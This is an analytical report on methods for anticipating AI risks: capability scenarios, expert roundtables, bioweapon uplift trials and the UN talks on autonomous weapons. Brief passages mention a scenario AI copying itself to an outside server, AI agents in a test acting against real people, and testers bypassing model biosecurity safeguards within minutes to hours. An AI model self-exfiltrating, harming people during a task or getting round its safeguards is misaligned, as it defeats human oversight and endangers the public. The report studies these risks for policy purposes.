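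In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) carried out the capability stage. They rated each scenario on nine scales, including language, creativity and robotics, where 5 is roughly human level. They also projected AI's time horizon for software tasks, at a 50% success rate, to mid-2030.

| Scenario | Software task | Mathematics and reasoning | Historical comparison |
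|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | 4 hours | Some university-level mathematics | Speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 |
| Progress Slows | 2 days | Researcher level in structured reasoning | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Progress Continues | 24 days | Beats experts at many forms of reasoning | Moore's law for computer chips |
| Progress Accelerates | Over a month | Beats experts at almost all forms of reasoning | Cost of DNA sequencing, 2000 to 2020 |

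These figures are simple projections. Progress Stalls doubles the time horizon of late 2025, which was therefore about two hours. Progress Continues assumes that it keeps doubling every seven months. Over the 57 months to mid-2030 that gives:

2 × 2^(57/7) ≈ 565 hours

This matches the 24 days in the table only if each day is counted as 24 hours. In eight-hour days it is about 70 days, so officials should not read it as a month's work.

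AI passed the OECD's lower bound at least as quickly as it passed the British one. Hobbs and colleagues stopped adding evidence in October 2025 and published in February 2026. By then, METR's estimated time horizon for software tasks was already about 12 hours, three times the figure for mid-2030 in the Progress Stalls scenario. The October proofs later went well beyond the scenario's "some university-level mathematics".

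The OECD's scenarios can show AI improving faster in some areas than in others, which the British set cannot do because it has a single capability score. The OECD rates capabilities separately, so an official can raise the level for mathematics without changing the level for robotics. It also includes variants in which capabilities improve unevenly. In one, "AI as a Narrow Tool", AI gets better at coding and proving theorems but not at much else.

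A finance ministry cannot tell from separate ratings what will happen to jobs or tax revenue, which worried the critics in the expert group. The OECD scenarios are better for tracking the technology, and the British ones for testing a policy.

The original OECD proposal also included assessing how likely each scenario was. Hobbs and colleagues judged the uncertainty too great to assign probabilities, but report that the experts they consulted mostly expected something like Progress Slows or Progress Continues. This is a good compromise, because readers learn what the experts expect without getting a number that looks more precise than it is.

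### Convincing stories and shared assumptions

Adding detail to a scenario makes it more convincing but less likely to come true. If a scenario has six independent features and each has an 80% chance, the chance of all six is 0.8^6, or about 26%. People tend to get this wrong. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported an experiment with professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then break off. The second group gave the higher estimate, even though an invasion followed by a break cannot be more likely than a break alone.

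Take-Off has plenty of such detail. A leaked memo suggests that the AI system tried to copy itself to an outside server, and its operators dismiss the warning signs. Frightening details may also be easier to remember than hopeful ones. When researchers showed the 2023 scenarios to members of the public, participants found the risks easy to imagine but the opportunities hard to grasp.

Scenario planners reply that a story's likelihood does not matter much if people use it properly. The Government Office for Science tells readers to suspend disbelief, and expects the real future to combine parts of several scenarios. This is a good answer for stress-testing. The Transformation Economy story helped to find a weakness in the hospital contract, and that weakness exists whether or not the scenario happens. The answer is less convincing when a department has to divide a budget, because the department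 then needs some view of the odds and may take it from the most memorable story.

The other objection is that a set of scenarios can include only what its writers think of. Comparing two sets is of limited help, because the same people often work on both. The British office thanks outside experts including Hamish Hobbs, first author of the OECD paper, and Francesca Rossi, who co-chairs the OECD's expert group. Both sets draw on METR's data, and a sentence about robots appears in both almost word for word. The OECD says its paper also contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose writers had advised on the paper. Agreement among these three documents is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among three independent ones.

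Planners try to address this with outside review and exercises on unexpected shocks. The British guide suggests asking what would happen if the whole world unexpectedly supported common safety standards. That is worth asking, but cooperation is already one of the six uncertainties, so the example hardly goes beyond the framework.

A better check would be to give the same evidence to a few people, preferably from other fields and countries, who have not seen the published scenarios, and ask them to write their own. The organisers would then look for anything in the new scenarios that the existing scales do not cover.

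## Convening an expert roundtable

Scenario writers mostly hear from outside experts one at a time, in interviews or through comments on a draft. At a *roundtable*, selected experts and officials talk to one another, and the chair or host usually writes up the discussion. A government can hold one in an afternoon, and ministers can take part. But the result depends heavily on how the organisers set up the meeting, and readers of the summary rarely learn those details.

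### What the organisers have to decide

The first decision is what the meeting is for. To find new risks, the organisers need people who know different things, and a point that only one guest makes may be the most valuable result. To judge a known risk, they need people who can weigh the evidence, and should come away with estimates and the reasons for them. To build agreement, they need people who can commit their organisations to it. One meeting can rarely serve all three purposes, because people negotiating a joint text tend to drop the unusual or disputed points that organisers should keep when looking for new risks.

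The purpose of the roundtable determines whom to invite. A health ministry looking for new risks might invite a hospital's network engineer, a nurse and a fraud investigator as well as AI researchers. About ten guests is enough for variety and still lets everyone speak several times. The US Senate's AI Insight Forums, nine closed meetings in autumn 2023, were often larger. *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (Miller, 2023) reports that the fourth had 16 guests and lasted two hours. That left seven and a half minutes per guest even if no senator spoke, and some guests felt rushed.

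Under the Chatham House rule, participants may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. An employee of an AI company may speak more frankly under this rule, but readers cannot tell whether a reassuring claim about a product came from its maker. The organisers could publish the guest list and label each claim with the speaker's type of employer, provided the group is large enough that individuals can't be identified.

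Many hosts send guests a briefing paper beforehand. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) began as a background guide for guests at a dialogue that July. Such a paper saves an hour of explaining the basics, but it also shows guests what the host considers important. If the aim is to find new risks, the host should collect a page of concerns from each guest before sending the briefing.

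Early speakers influence later ones, so junior guests should generally go first, and the chair should give no opinion until the end. The bioengineering scan described earlier had a similar rule for people who proposed an issue.

The organisers should also agree beforehand who will write the summary and how it will record dissent. The Federation of American Scientists held a roundtable on AI and cyber risk, and its *AI Cyber Global Risk* (2026) lists policy options based on the discussion "and subsequent analysis". Hosts may add their own ideas, but they should mark which options the guests supported.

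As with a horizon scan, the organisers should decide before the meeting who will respond to the result and by when.

### Roundtables and surveys

A survey is better than a roundtable for finding out what experts as a group believe. Results from LEAP, the forecasting panel described earlier, can show exactly how much its experts disagree, whereas readers of a roundtable summary would probably learn only that views differed.

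A roundtable is better when nobody yet knows what to ask. Guests can challenge the question, ask what someone means by "autonomous", or combine facts that none of them would have connected alone. For example, a tester may know that a model can imitate a supplier's emails over a long correspondence, and a hospital buyer may know that the finance office accepts new bank details by email. Together they can describe a fraud that neither would have listed.

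Groups are not very good at pooling information that only some members have. In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of students to choose among three candidates for student president. When every member had all the information, more than four in five groups picked the best candidate. When the researchers divided some of the information among the members, so that each group still had all of it between them, fewer than one in four did. Later experiments found that groups spend most of their time on facts everybody already has. A chair looking for unlisted risks should therefore begin by asking each guest for something nobody else in the room is likely to know.

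Meeting people can also persuade an official when a table of percentages may not. After a day of roundtables at Bletchley Park, the Dutch digital minister, Alexandra van Huffelen, said the discussions had convinced her of the need to regulate as fast as possible. Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit* quotes her comparing the companies' accounts of their own safety policies to "school kids marking their own homework". This is an advantage of the format, but it also allows a persuasive guest to influence policy without good evidence.

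### Bletchley Park, 1 November 2023

The first day of the summit had eight roundtables, four on risks and four on what developers, governments, the international community and scientists should do. The organisers kept the press out. For each roundtable, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) gives a short list of points, which officials had discussed with the chair.

Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences chaired the roundtable on unpredictable advances in AI capability. His summary makes three claims that matter for anticipating those advances.

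The first claim is that frontier models could already do far more than many people had predicted a few years earlier, and that as investment grew, future systems would very likely continue to surprise even their creators. Later events fit this well. In 2026, for example, two models substantially beat both of AISI's trends for hacking. But the claim is almost impossible to disprove, because somebody will always be surprised by something.

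In a stricter version, a panel would predict how the next five leading models will score on ten named tests. Before each model comes out, the panel would give a range for each score, wide enough that it expects to be right 90% of the time. About five of the 50 results should then fall outside the ranges. If 20 do, the panel is being surprised much more often than it expects. The results are not independent, since one unusually good model could beat many ranges at once, but they would still be much better evidence than a general impression.

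The second claim is that models will connect to other systems and gain abilities from them, in so many possible combinations that developers will struggle to anticipate the results before release. The arithmetic supports this. A model that can use any selection from 20 outside tools has:

2^20 = 1,048,576 possible combinations

At one minute per combination, testing every combination of tools would take about two years, but testing just the 190 pairs would take a little over three hours. Since many dangerous combinations may need only two or three tools, it is still worth testing a carefully chosen subset.

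The third claim is that nobody can withdraw an openly released model if it turns out to be dangerous. This is the strongest of the three because it follows from how copying works and does not depend on a forecast. It does not settle whether to release a particular model, and the summary also lists transparency and enabling research as benefits of open models.

Zeng's group wanted developers to test new models rigorously and in secure conditions, even when the models promised great benefits. That advice looks stronger now that AI agents in one of AISI's routine tests have acted against real people and organisations.

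### What the summaries leave out

The eight summaries contain no probabilities and hardly any dates or thresholds. Participants in the misuse roundtable, for example, thought the best models of 2023 made attacks "slightly easier" for less sophisticated criminals. A biosecurity official would need to know whether that meant 1% more successful attacks or 30%.

The summaries also don't name anyone who disagreed. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the government's AI taskforce, told the summit that there was "a wide range of beliefs in this room" about how certain and severe the risks were, but the summaries include little of that range. The summary of the roundtable on loss of control, chaired by the Singaporean minister Josephine Teo, mentions a possible pause in some aspects of frontier development, but readers cannot tell whether one guest or most of them suggested it.

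Some of the disagreement may have come from different uses of the word "existential". Teo's group concluded that current models "do not present an existential risk". The group on AI in society, chaired by Marietje Schaake of Stanford, concluded that known frontier AI posed risks that were "an existential threat to democracy", human rights and equality. The first group apparently meant human survival, and the second meant the survival of institutions and rights. The statements appear a few paragraphs apart without comment, though someone could have pointed out the difference if the two groups had met.

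The hosts mostly wanted agreement, and they got it. China attended, and 28 countries and the European Union signed a joint declaration on AI safety. Invitees might have sent less senior people, or nobody, if they had expected their arguments to be published. The summaries are a reasonable diplomatic record but weak evidence about what AI will do.

### Three other formats

Other organisers have made different choices.

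| Exercise | Participants | Published record | Who controls the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley roundtables | About 100 guests across the summit | Short summaries, with no names attached to views | UK government, in discussion with the chairs |
| CSET and Google DeepMind | Ten, by video | A report on themes | The hosts |
| Senate Insight Forums | More than 150 over nine meetings | Guests' written statements and a policy roadmap | Four senators |
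| International AI Safety Report | More than 100 experts | A long report with references | The chair |

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, held the smallest roundtable with Google DeepMind in July 2023 to discuss where AI was heading and what governments and companies should do. It was one of nine roundtables that Google DeepMind organised with outside partners that year, according to the company's *The Changing Landscape of AI*.

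The roundtable's participants were more specific than those at Bletchley. Google DeepMind's *Levers and ideas* quotes their complaint that most debates about AI's future "are anchored in current technologies". The report described five ways in which developers were already extending their models: handling images and sound as well as text, using tools, reasoning and planning more deeply, remembering more, and interacting with other AI systems. Officials could have designed a test for each of these and tracked progress. The group also judged that evaluations could at best give early warning of some risks.

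The roundtable report is much less clear about who believed what. It says "several participants" thought that the current arrangements might leave too much of the responsibility for managing risk with industry. *Exploring Risks at the AI Research Frontier* (2023), from PNNL, an American national laboratory that took part, names all ten participants. Three worked for CSET, three for Google DeepMind and one for Microsoft. Academics who held this view were probably asking for stronger government oversight, whereas company employees may have been asking to share the blame. The roundtable report also suggests reducing liability for companies that disclose problems responsibly. It matters who supported this too, because it may be a sensible way to get information but would also save the companies money.

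The Senate forums were supposed to replace the usual hearing, at which senators question witnesses in turn. In VentureBeat's *Senate begins private AI meetings*, Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, said he wanted experts "talking to one another" while senators listened. MeriTalk's *Senate Working Group's AI Policy Roadmap Calls for $32B Funding Boost* reports that only the four senators who led the forums could ask questions. Senator Elizabeth Warren called closed sessions for technology giants a "terrible precedent" for making law.

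The four senators, writing as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, replied that the forums supplemented committee hearings and let experts challenge one another candidly. They also published the guests' written statements, as Bletchley's hosts could have done, so outsiders can check what each person argued in writing.

The senators' roadmap, published in May 2024, disappointed many participants. It called for at least $32 billion a year for non-defence AI innovation and left most legislation for committees to consider. *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) collects the reactions. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had attended the second forum, thought the process could have brought together varied views but the report failed to do so. The heads of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, called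 the forums "a stalling tactic". Nobody can prove that Congress would have acted faster without the forums, but the committees had no duty to respond to the roadmap and no deadline.

### A standing panel with written review

The *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of the Bletchley summit, replaces most of the live discussion with drafts and comments. More than 30 people write it under Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist. Subject specialists review early drafts. A combined draft then goes to a panel of experts nominated by governments and international bodies, a group of senior advisers, companies, and civil society organisations. The 2026 edition lists 18 companies among its reviewers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

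The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for the first report. The panel must meet at least twice for each report, and the chair tries to bring members to a consensus. If that fails, the chair decides. Members who still disagree may have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. The rules also require openness about contributors' interests.

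This is slower than a roundtable, but readers can check much more because claims come with references. Reviewers also have time to look things up and can object without interrupting a minister. It is the best of the four formats for judging known risks but is less suited to finding new ones, since writers summarising published research will usually be late to notice something nobody has published.

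Participation is still a problem for this format. The US government declined to back the 2026 report, although most of the leading developers are American. American academics and companies still contributed, so the report lost more political influence than expertise. Britain will continue to provide the secretariat until the participating countries agree on a permanent host.

The United Nations also has a scientific panel on AI. Its preliminary report, published in July 2026, covers seven areas, from security to child safety, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Bengio co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, and he was also a guest at the Senate's eighth forum. He is an obvious choice for all three bodies, but because he took part in each, officials should not count their agreement as three independent opinions.

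### Missing guests and interested ones

Two days before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 organisations called it a "missed opportunity" in an open letter to the prime minister. Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (2023) reports that they complained the summit had marginalised the communities and workers most affected by AI. In the letter, quoted by UNI Global Union, they also objected to speculation about remote dangers from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules".

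The guest list partly supports the criticism. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) counted 40 industry and related organisations, of which 34 were technology companies. Half of the 40 had their headquarters in the United States. But the official list of attending organisations, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), also includes the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, civil society groups known for their work on present harms. The criticism is stronger when it comes to workers. Van Huffelen herself asked for more trade unions and "ordinary people" at future summits.

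Matt Clifford, who helped plan the summit, replied that a small venue and a tight focus limited it to about 100 people, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023). The government also pointed to 24 events that it and partners such as the Royal Society had arranged beforehand. In its summary of those events, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the government warns that a view may have come from only one participant and that nobody had to provide evidence.

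It is fair to limit the size of a discussion, but that does not explain which people to leave out. Workers would also have improved the forecasts, because a nurse or a warehouse worker may notice people using a model in an unexpected way long before its developer does. Consulting workers at earlier events in October is a poor substitute, because it does not let them question chief executives in November.

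The Senate forums had more union guests, but still only 13 of the 127 at the first seven. About 60% of the guests at the first and most visible forum were well-known figures from large technology companies.

Participants from AI companies know things that others don't, but they also have a stake in the answer. The Government Office for Science warned in 2023 that many of the experts who expected AGI to arrive soon had a commercial interest in it. It thought companies' need for investment and users was highly likely to affect what their staff said in private as well as in public, so holding the roundtable in private does not remove the problem.

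At the Senate's eighth forum, the bias seemed to run in the opposite direction. Schumer asked the 17 guests to state their "p(doom)", the probability that AGI leads to catastrophe, in 30 seconds or less. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said afterwards that several answered zero and that they were almost exactly the people with a financial interest. Nobody published the answers, so this rests on his recollection. Both biases would make commercial sense, since a company benefits if investors think its product will be very powerful and senators think it will be safe. An organiser should therefore consider in which direction a guest's interest might bias each answer, rather than discount everything the guest says.

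Excluding these guests would be a mistake, because outsiders generally cannot see how the models work. Of the 50 experts the Government Office for Science named and thanked, seven were from Google DeepMind. People with a stake in the technology can also be right. In 2023, several people at frontier laboratories expected fast progress, while most independent forecasters underestimated its pace.

Conflicts of interest can also arise outside companies. Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* that the UN's scientific panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Organisers should ask every guest, including academics and charity staff, about their employers, shares and recent funding, and publish the answers with the summary.

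### Private estimates, critics and minority views

Even guests with no stake in the answer may go along with the group. In *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955), the psychologist Solomon Asch described asking students to say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. People working alone were almost never wrong. When Asch placed each student in a group whose other members had secretly agreed to give wrong answers, the students gave the group's answer about 37% of the time. AI experts may be more stubborn than students, but questions about future AI are much harder than comparing lines, so deferring to colleagues can seem reasonable.

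Schumer's question about doom had the same design flaw, because the last guest to answer had already heard the other 16. At the first forum, he had asked for a show of hands on whether government should help regulate AI, and every guest raised a hand. They may have been sincere, but it would have been hard for a technology executive to disagree in front of more than 65 senators.

The simplest remedy is to collect written estimates before anyone speaks, as in the IDEA protocol. Suppose nine experts privately estimate the chance that an AI-run attack will close a British hospital for a day by the end of 2028. Their estimates are 5%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 20%, 20%, 30%, 60% and 80%. After an hour's discussion, all nine estimates are between 15% and 30%. A minister who sees only the second set will think that the experts largely agree. The first set shows that two of them were initially far more worried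 than the rest, and the chair should find out why.

Another remedy is to appoint a critic. When one other person in Asch's groups gave the right answers, the students made only about a quarter as many mistakes, so a single dissenter can free others to speak. But in 2001 the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that people came up with better ideas when facing someone who really disagreed than when facing someone playing the part. Organisers should first look for a guest who rejects the likely conclusion, and assign the role only if they cannot find one. Either way, the critic needs the papers early and a fixed place on the agenda.

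Lastly, the organisers can publish minority views. The *International AI Safety Report* allows this only for its panel members, whom governments and international bodies nominate, and not for the companies and charities that review drafts. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed notes of dissent for the UN's panel too, and an advisory council that could change a report's wording by a two-thirds vote. The vote might win governments' support, but it would also let them overrule the scientists on a question of fact, which makes the notes of dissent more important.

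A minority view is most useful if the dissenters write it themselves and say what would change their minds. At Zeng's roundtable, a guest who favoured open release could have written 100 words on why its benefits outweighed the danger and what kind of misuse would show otherwise. Officials could now check that statement against three years of evidence.

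## Consulting experts on bioweapon assistance and autonomous weapons

For years, official lists of dangers have included AI helping someone make a biological weapon and armies letting machines choose and attack targets. Experts have met many times about both. Concerns about biological weapons led to laboratory trials within about two years, while the United Nations (UN) talks on autonomous weapons took 13 years to start drafting rules.

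### Three meetings on AI and biology

On 11 February 2025, RAND and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, brought together about 25 experts in Paris during the international AI summit. The experts came from government, industry and research institutions. They filled in questionnaires beforehand and held three sessions, on risk thresholds, research priorities and collaboration.

*Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney and colleagues, 2025) reports that the participants wanted to move from broad scenarios to "if-then" rules, which tie a measurable trigger to a response chosen in advance. For example, if beginners with an AI model completed a harmless practice task twice as often as beginners with a search engine, the developer would have to restrict access to the model. Such a rule can work even when nobody can estimate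 the probability of an attack. But somebody still has to choose the trigger, and RAND's summary lists eight proposed actions without suggesting a trigger or mentioning any disagreements.

The Federation of American Scientists held a larger roundtable in Washington on 12 June 2025, with over 50 experts, including congressional staff. According to its report, *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), some participants worried most about chatbots, which could give many more people the knowledge to attempt something dangerous. Others focused on specialised design tools, which could let trained scientists do things that were previously beyond them. Sceptics replied that biology still depends on practical skill and unpredictable experiments, so nobody could say how quickly either kind of tool would matter. The disagreement affects policy because making a chatbot refuse dangerous questions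 does not stop a scientist from misusing a separate design tool.

Participants broadly agreed that testing was too slow. One pointed out that the research shaping policy in 2025 had come out in 2024 and used models from 2022. They also favoured several layers of defence: safeguards in the models, checks by companies that sell synthetic DNA, disease monitoring, and preparation for an outbreak. As a warning about monitoring, the report cites BioWatch, an American system for detecting biological attacks on cities, which raised so many false alarms over natural microbes that people stopped trusting it.

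The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks from AI, co-organised and funded this roundtable. One of its staff wrote a briefing paper for the guests. The paper fairly presented the evidence, which at that point showed little help from AI. As with its cyber roundtable, the Federation did not report which policy options the guests supported.

The biggest of the three meetings took place on 8 and 9 April 2026 at Asilomar in California. More than 100 people came from AI companies, American national laboratories, foreign ministries and universities, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *CNS Organizes Iconic Asilomar Conference on AI and WMD* (2026). Afterwards the organisers published seven principles. *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026)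 states that the conference secretariat adopted them after hearing the experts, and reports no vote or dissent.

| Meeting | Participants | Main result | Disagreement on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris, February 2025 | About 25 | If-then rules and eight proposed actions | None |
| Washington, June 2025 | Over 50 | Three findings and five policy options | Which tools matter most, and how far practical skill limits them |
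| Asilomar, April 2026 | Over 100 | Seven principles | None |

The first Asilomar principle is that AI "must protect human survival". Hardly anyone would oppose this, but it is too vague to test. Scientists who met at the same place in 1975 to discuss genetic engineering voted on a much more specific statement. It matched types of experiment to levels of containment, so a laboratory could tell whether it was following the advice.

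The organisers' own article, *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026), offers a better idea by calling for a standing forum of AI developers and security experts. Developers may be the first to notice a new capability, but they need weapons experts to judge whether it makes an attack easier.

### Comparing models with experts

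Officials most need to know a model's *uplift*, which is how much more success a person has at a task with access to the AI system than with only the other tools available. A model may provide a lot of information about viruses but little uplift if the same information is easy to find online.

The early studies, published in January 2024, tested planning and knowledge. RAND asked 36 people, in small teams, to plan a biological attack on paper. Some teams had a chatbot and the internet, and others had only the internet. Expert judges found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. RAND's teams used public models that sometimes refused to help, whereas OpenAI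 supplied a version of GPT-4 that refused less often. Both studies are now out of date because today's models are much better.

AISI instead compared the models directly with experts. It wrote over 280 open-ended questions in each of biology and chemistry, on subjects such as experiment design and laboratory techniques. Its baseline for human experts was 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models passed the biology baseline in early 2024, and by late 2025 the best scored up to about 61%, which is 60% higher than the experts in relative terms.

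The gap was wider on questions about why an experiment had gone wrong. Biology experts scored 44% on these, and the best models scored about 83%. In mid-2025, models also began to beat experts on questions that included laboratory photographs. This matters because a beginner may not know how to describe a problem in words.

AISI then tested people as well as models, and found that non-experts who used AI to write instructions for a virology procedure had 4.7 times the odds of producing a workable version, compared with people who had only the internet. The difference in success rates is smaller than this ratio suggests. If 20% of the internet group succeeded, for example, their odds would be 0.25, or one success for every four failures. Multiplying by 4.7 gives odds of about 1.18, which is a success rate of 54%, or 2.7 times as high.

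Safeguards may keep some of this help from attackers. AISI found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested, but these workarounds are getting harder to find. AISI experts needed ten minutes to get past one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and over seven hours for a model released six months later. AISI expects a novice would need far longer. Open-weight models offer much less protection, because users can easily remove their tendency to refuse.

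### What happened in the laboratory

By April 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outscored virologists on test questions, but METR (2026) explains that this did not show whether a beginner could use such a model to do laboratory work. Researchers had to test that with beginners in a laboratory.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which ten employees without laboratory experience did a standard exercise with bacteria. The results slightly favoured AI, but ten people are far too few to show much.

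A much larger trial, whose results Parry and colleagues asked people to predict, began two weeks after the Washington roundtable. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks of four-hour sessions, the participants attempted five tasks that modelled parts of making a virus, without using a dangerous one.

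The participants learned the safety rules, but nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to choose. The AI models had their safety filters switched off, so refusals were less of a problem than in RAND's study. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, but had no authority over its design.

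Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Nine successes are too few to show that AI made no difference. The result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

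The AI group did better on measures of partial progress, with a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore makes it unlikely that the models of mid-2025 gave beginners a very large uplift, but they may still have given a useful one.

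AI helps novices much more with computer-based biology tasks than with laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites a study of eight sets of computer-based tasks in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet.

### The dispute over hands-on skill

One explanation for this gap is *tacit knowledge*, skill that people acquire by practice and cannot easily write down, such as telling by eye whether cells are healthy. The political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that even state weapons programmes, with money and trained scientists, struggled because experienced teams held so much of the know-how. If she is right, a chatbot solves only one of an attacker's problems, and probably not the hardest.

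Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) of SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks, reply in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the term “tacit knowledge” lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They argue that people can learn basic techniques in days or weeks but need years of experience to diagnose an unfamiliar failure. They warn officials not to rely on attackers' inexperience as a defence.

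The trial partly supports them. The researchers had expected growing cells to depend heavily on tacit knowledge, yet more than half the people without AI managed it. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful source, ahead of any single AI model, which suggests that video can teach some skills that are hard to put in writing.

SecureBio and RAND then went back to the trial's records to see why people with AI had failed. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) concluded that in one task, many had failed before their practical skill mattered, and that the models had often given them wrong advice. Fifty-six people seemed to have chosen the right materials, but judging by their notebooks, only 29 had used a plan that could have worked. Twelve succeeded, which is 41% of those 29. Measured against all 56, the success rate is 21%, which would suggest that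 most failed through lack of practical skill.

This is strong evidence that bad advice was part of the problem. But 41% may be too high for the average beginner, because people who found a workable plan may also have been better at lab work. And 17 of the 29 still failed, so practical skill was probably a barrier too.

For a government, the barriers differ most importantly in how long they will last. Developers can correct bad advice in the next model, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes. Practical skill will probably change more slowly, although better use of images and video could help there too. The obvious way to settle the dispute would be to repeat the trial with current models and more people. If bad advice was the main barrier, many more of the AI group should now finish.

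A new trial should also include people with some training. The review of AI and biosecurity suggests such people may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and recognise a wrong answer. Both laboratory trials tested beginners. But in the five worrying cases of biology work with its model Claude that Anthropic published in September 2026, the users were scientists, according to Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*.

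Even a perfect trial would measure only how well people do the tasks, not the risk of an attack. Hong and colleagues' trial left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, and a real attacker also has to want to do harm and avoid being caught. Analysts can fill these gaps with estimates, as in the 2025 forecasts of epidemic risk.

### Thirteen years in Geneva

The talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons. Its members agreed in November 2013 to discuss the subject and held a four-day meeting of experts in May 2014. After two more meetings, they set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in 2017.

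The group's name is a little misleading, because many of its members are diplomats, lawyers and military officers who speak for their governments. Scientists and campaigners can address the meetings but do not make the decisions. Unlike guests at the Washington roundtable, delegates in Geneva usually need new instructions from home before they can change their position.

In 2019 the members endorsed 11 guiding principles, including that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for their use. In 2023 they told the group to draw up elements of a possible agreement by 2026, without deciding whether it would be binding.

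That decision was still open when the members met for a review conference in November 2026. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) sets out the main positions:

- The United States preferred voluntary norms. It had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, according to *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), in the Science Diplomat.
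- Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons and raised procedural objections. It had earlier argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.
- Seven states pressed hardest for a binding treaty: Austria, Brazil, Mexico, Panama, Belgium, Ireland and New Zealand. They wanted governments to negotiate it within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a report in the Guardian.

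In *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding agreement, though JURIST describes some of them as only open to negotiating one. The 98 are a large majority of the treaty's 128 members, but the treaty works by consensus, so one government can block an agreement.

After an all-night session, the conference reached a compromise on 21 November. The expert group will draft an agreement in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, Julien Thöni, called this a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate binding rules. Both reactions are reasonable, because the group now has to write rules as well as discuss them, but in 2028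 any member will still be able to stop them from becoming law.

States that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the consensus process. Supporters of bans on landmines and cluster munitions did so and produced treaties in 1997 and 2008, but the United States, Russia and China never joined either one. Requiring consensus keeps the major military powers in the negotiations, but it also lets them limit what the other states can agree to there.

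### Military AI in 2026

Armed forces used AI heavily during the diplomatic talks. In the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, Maven, an AI-enabled system made by the American company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) also covers a strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

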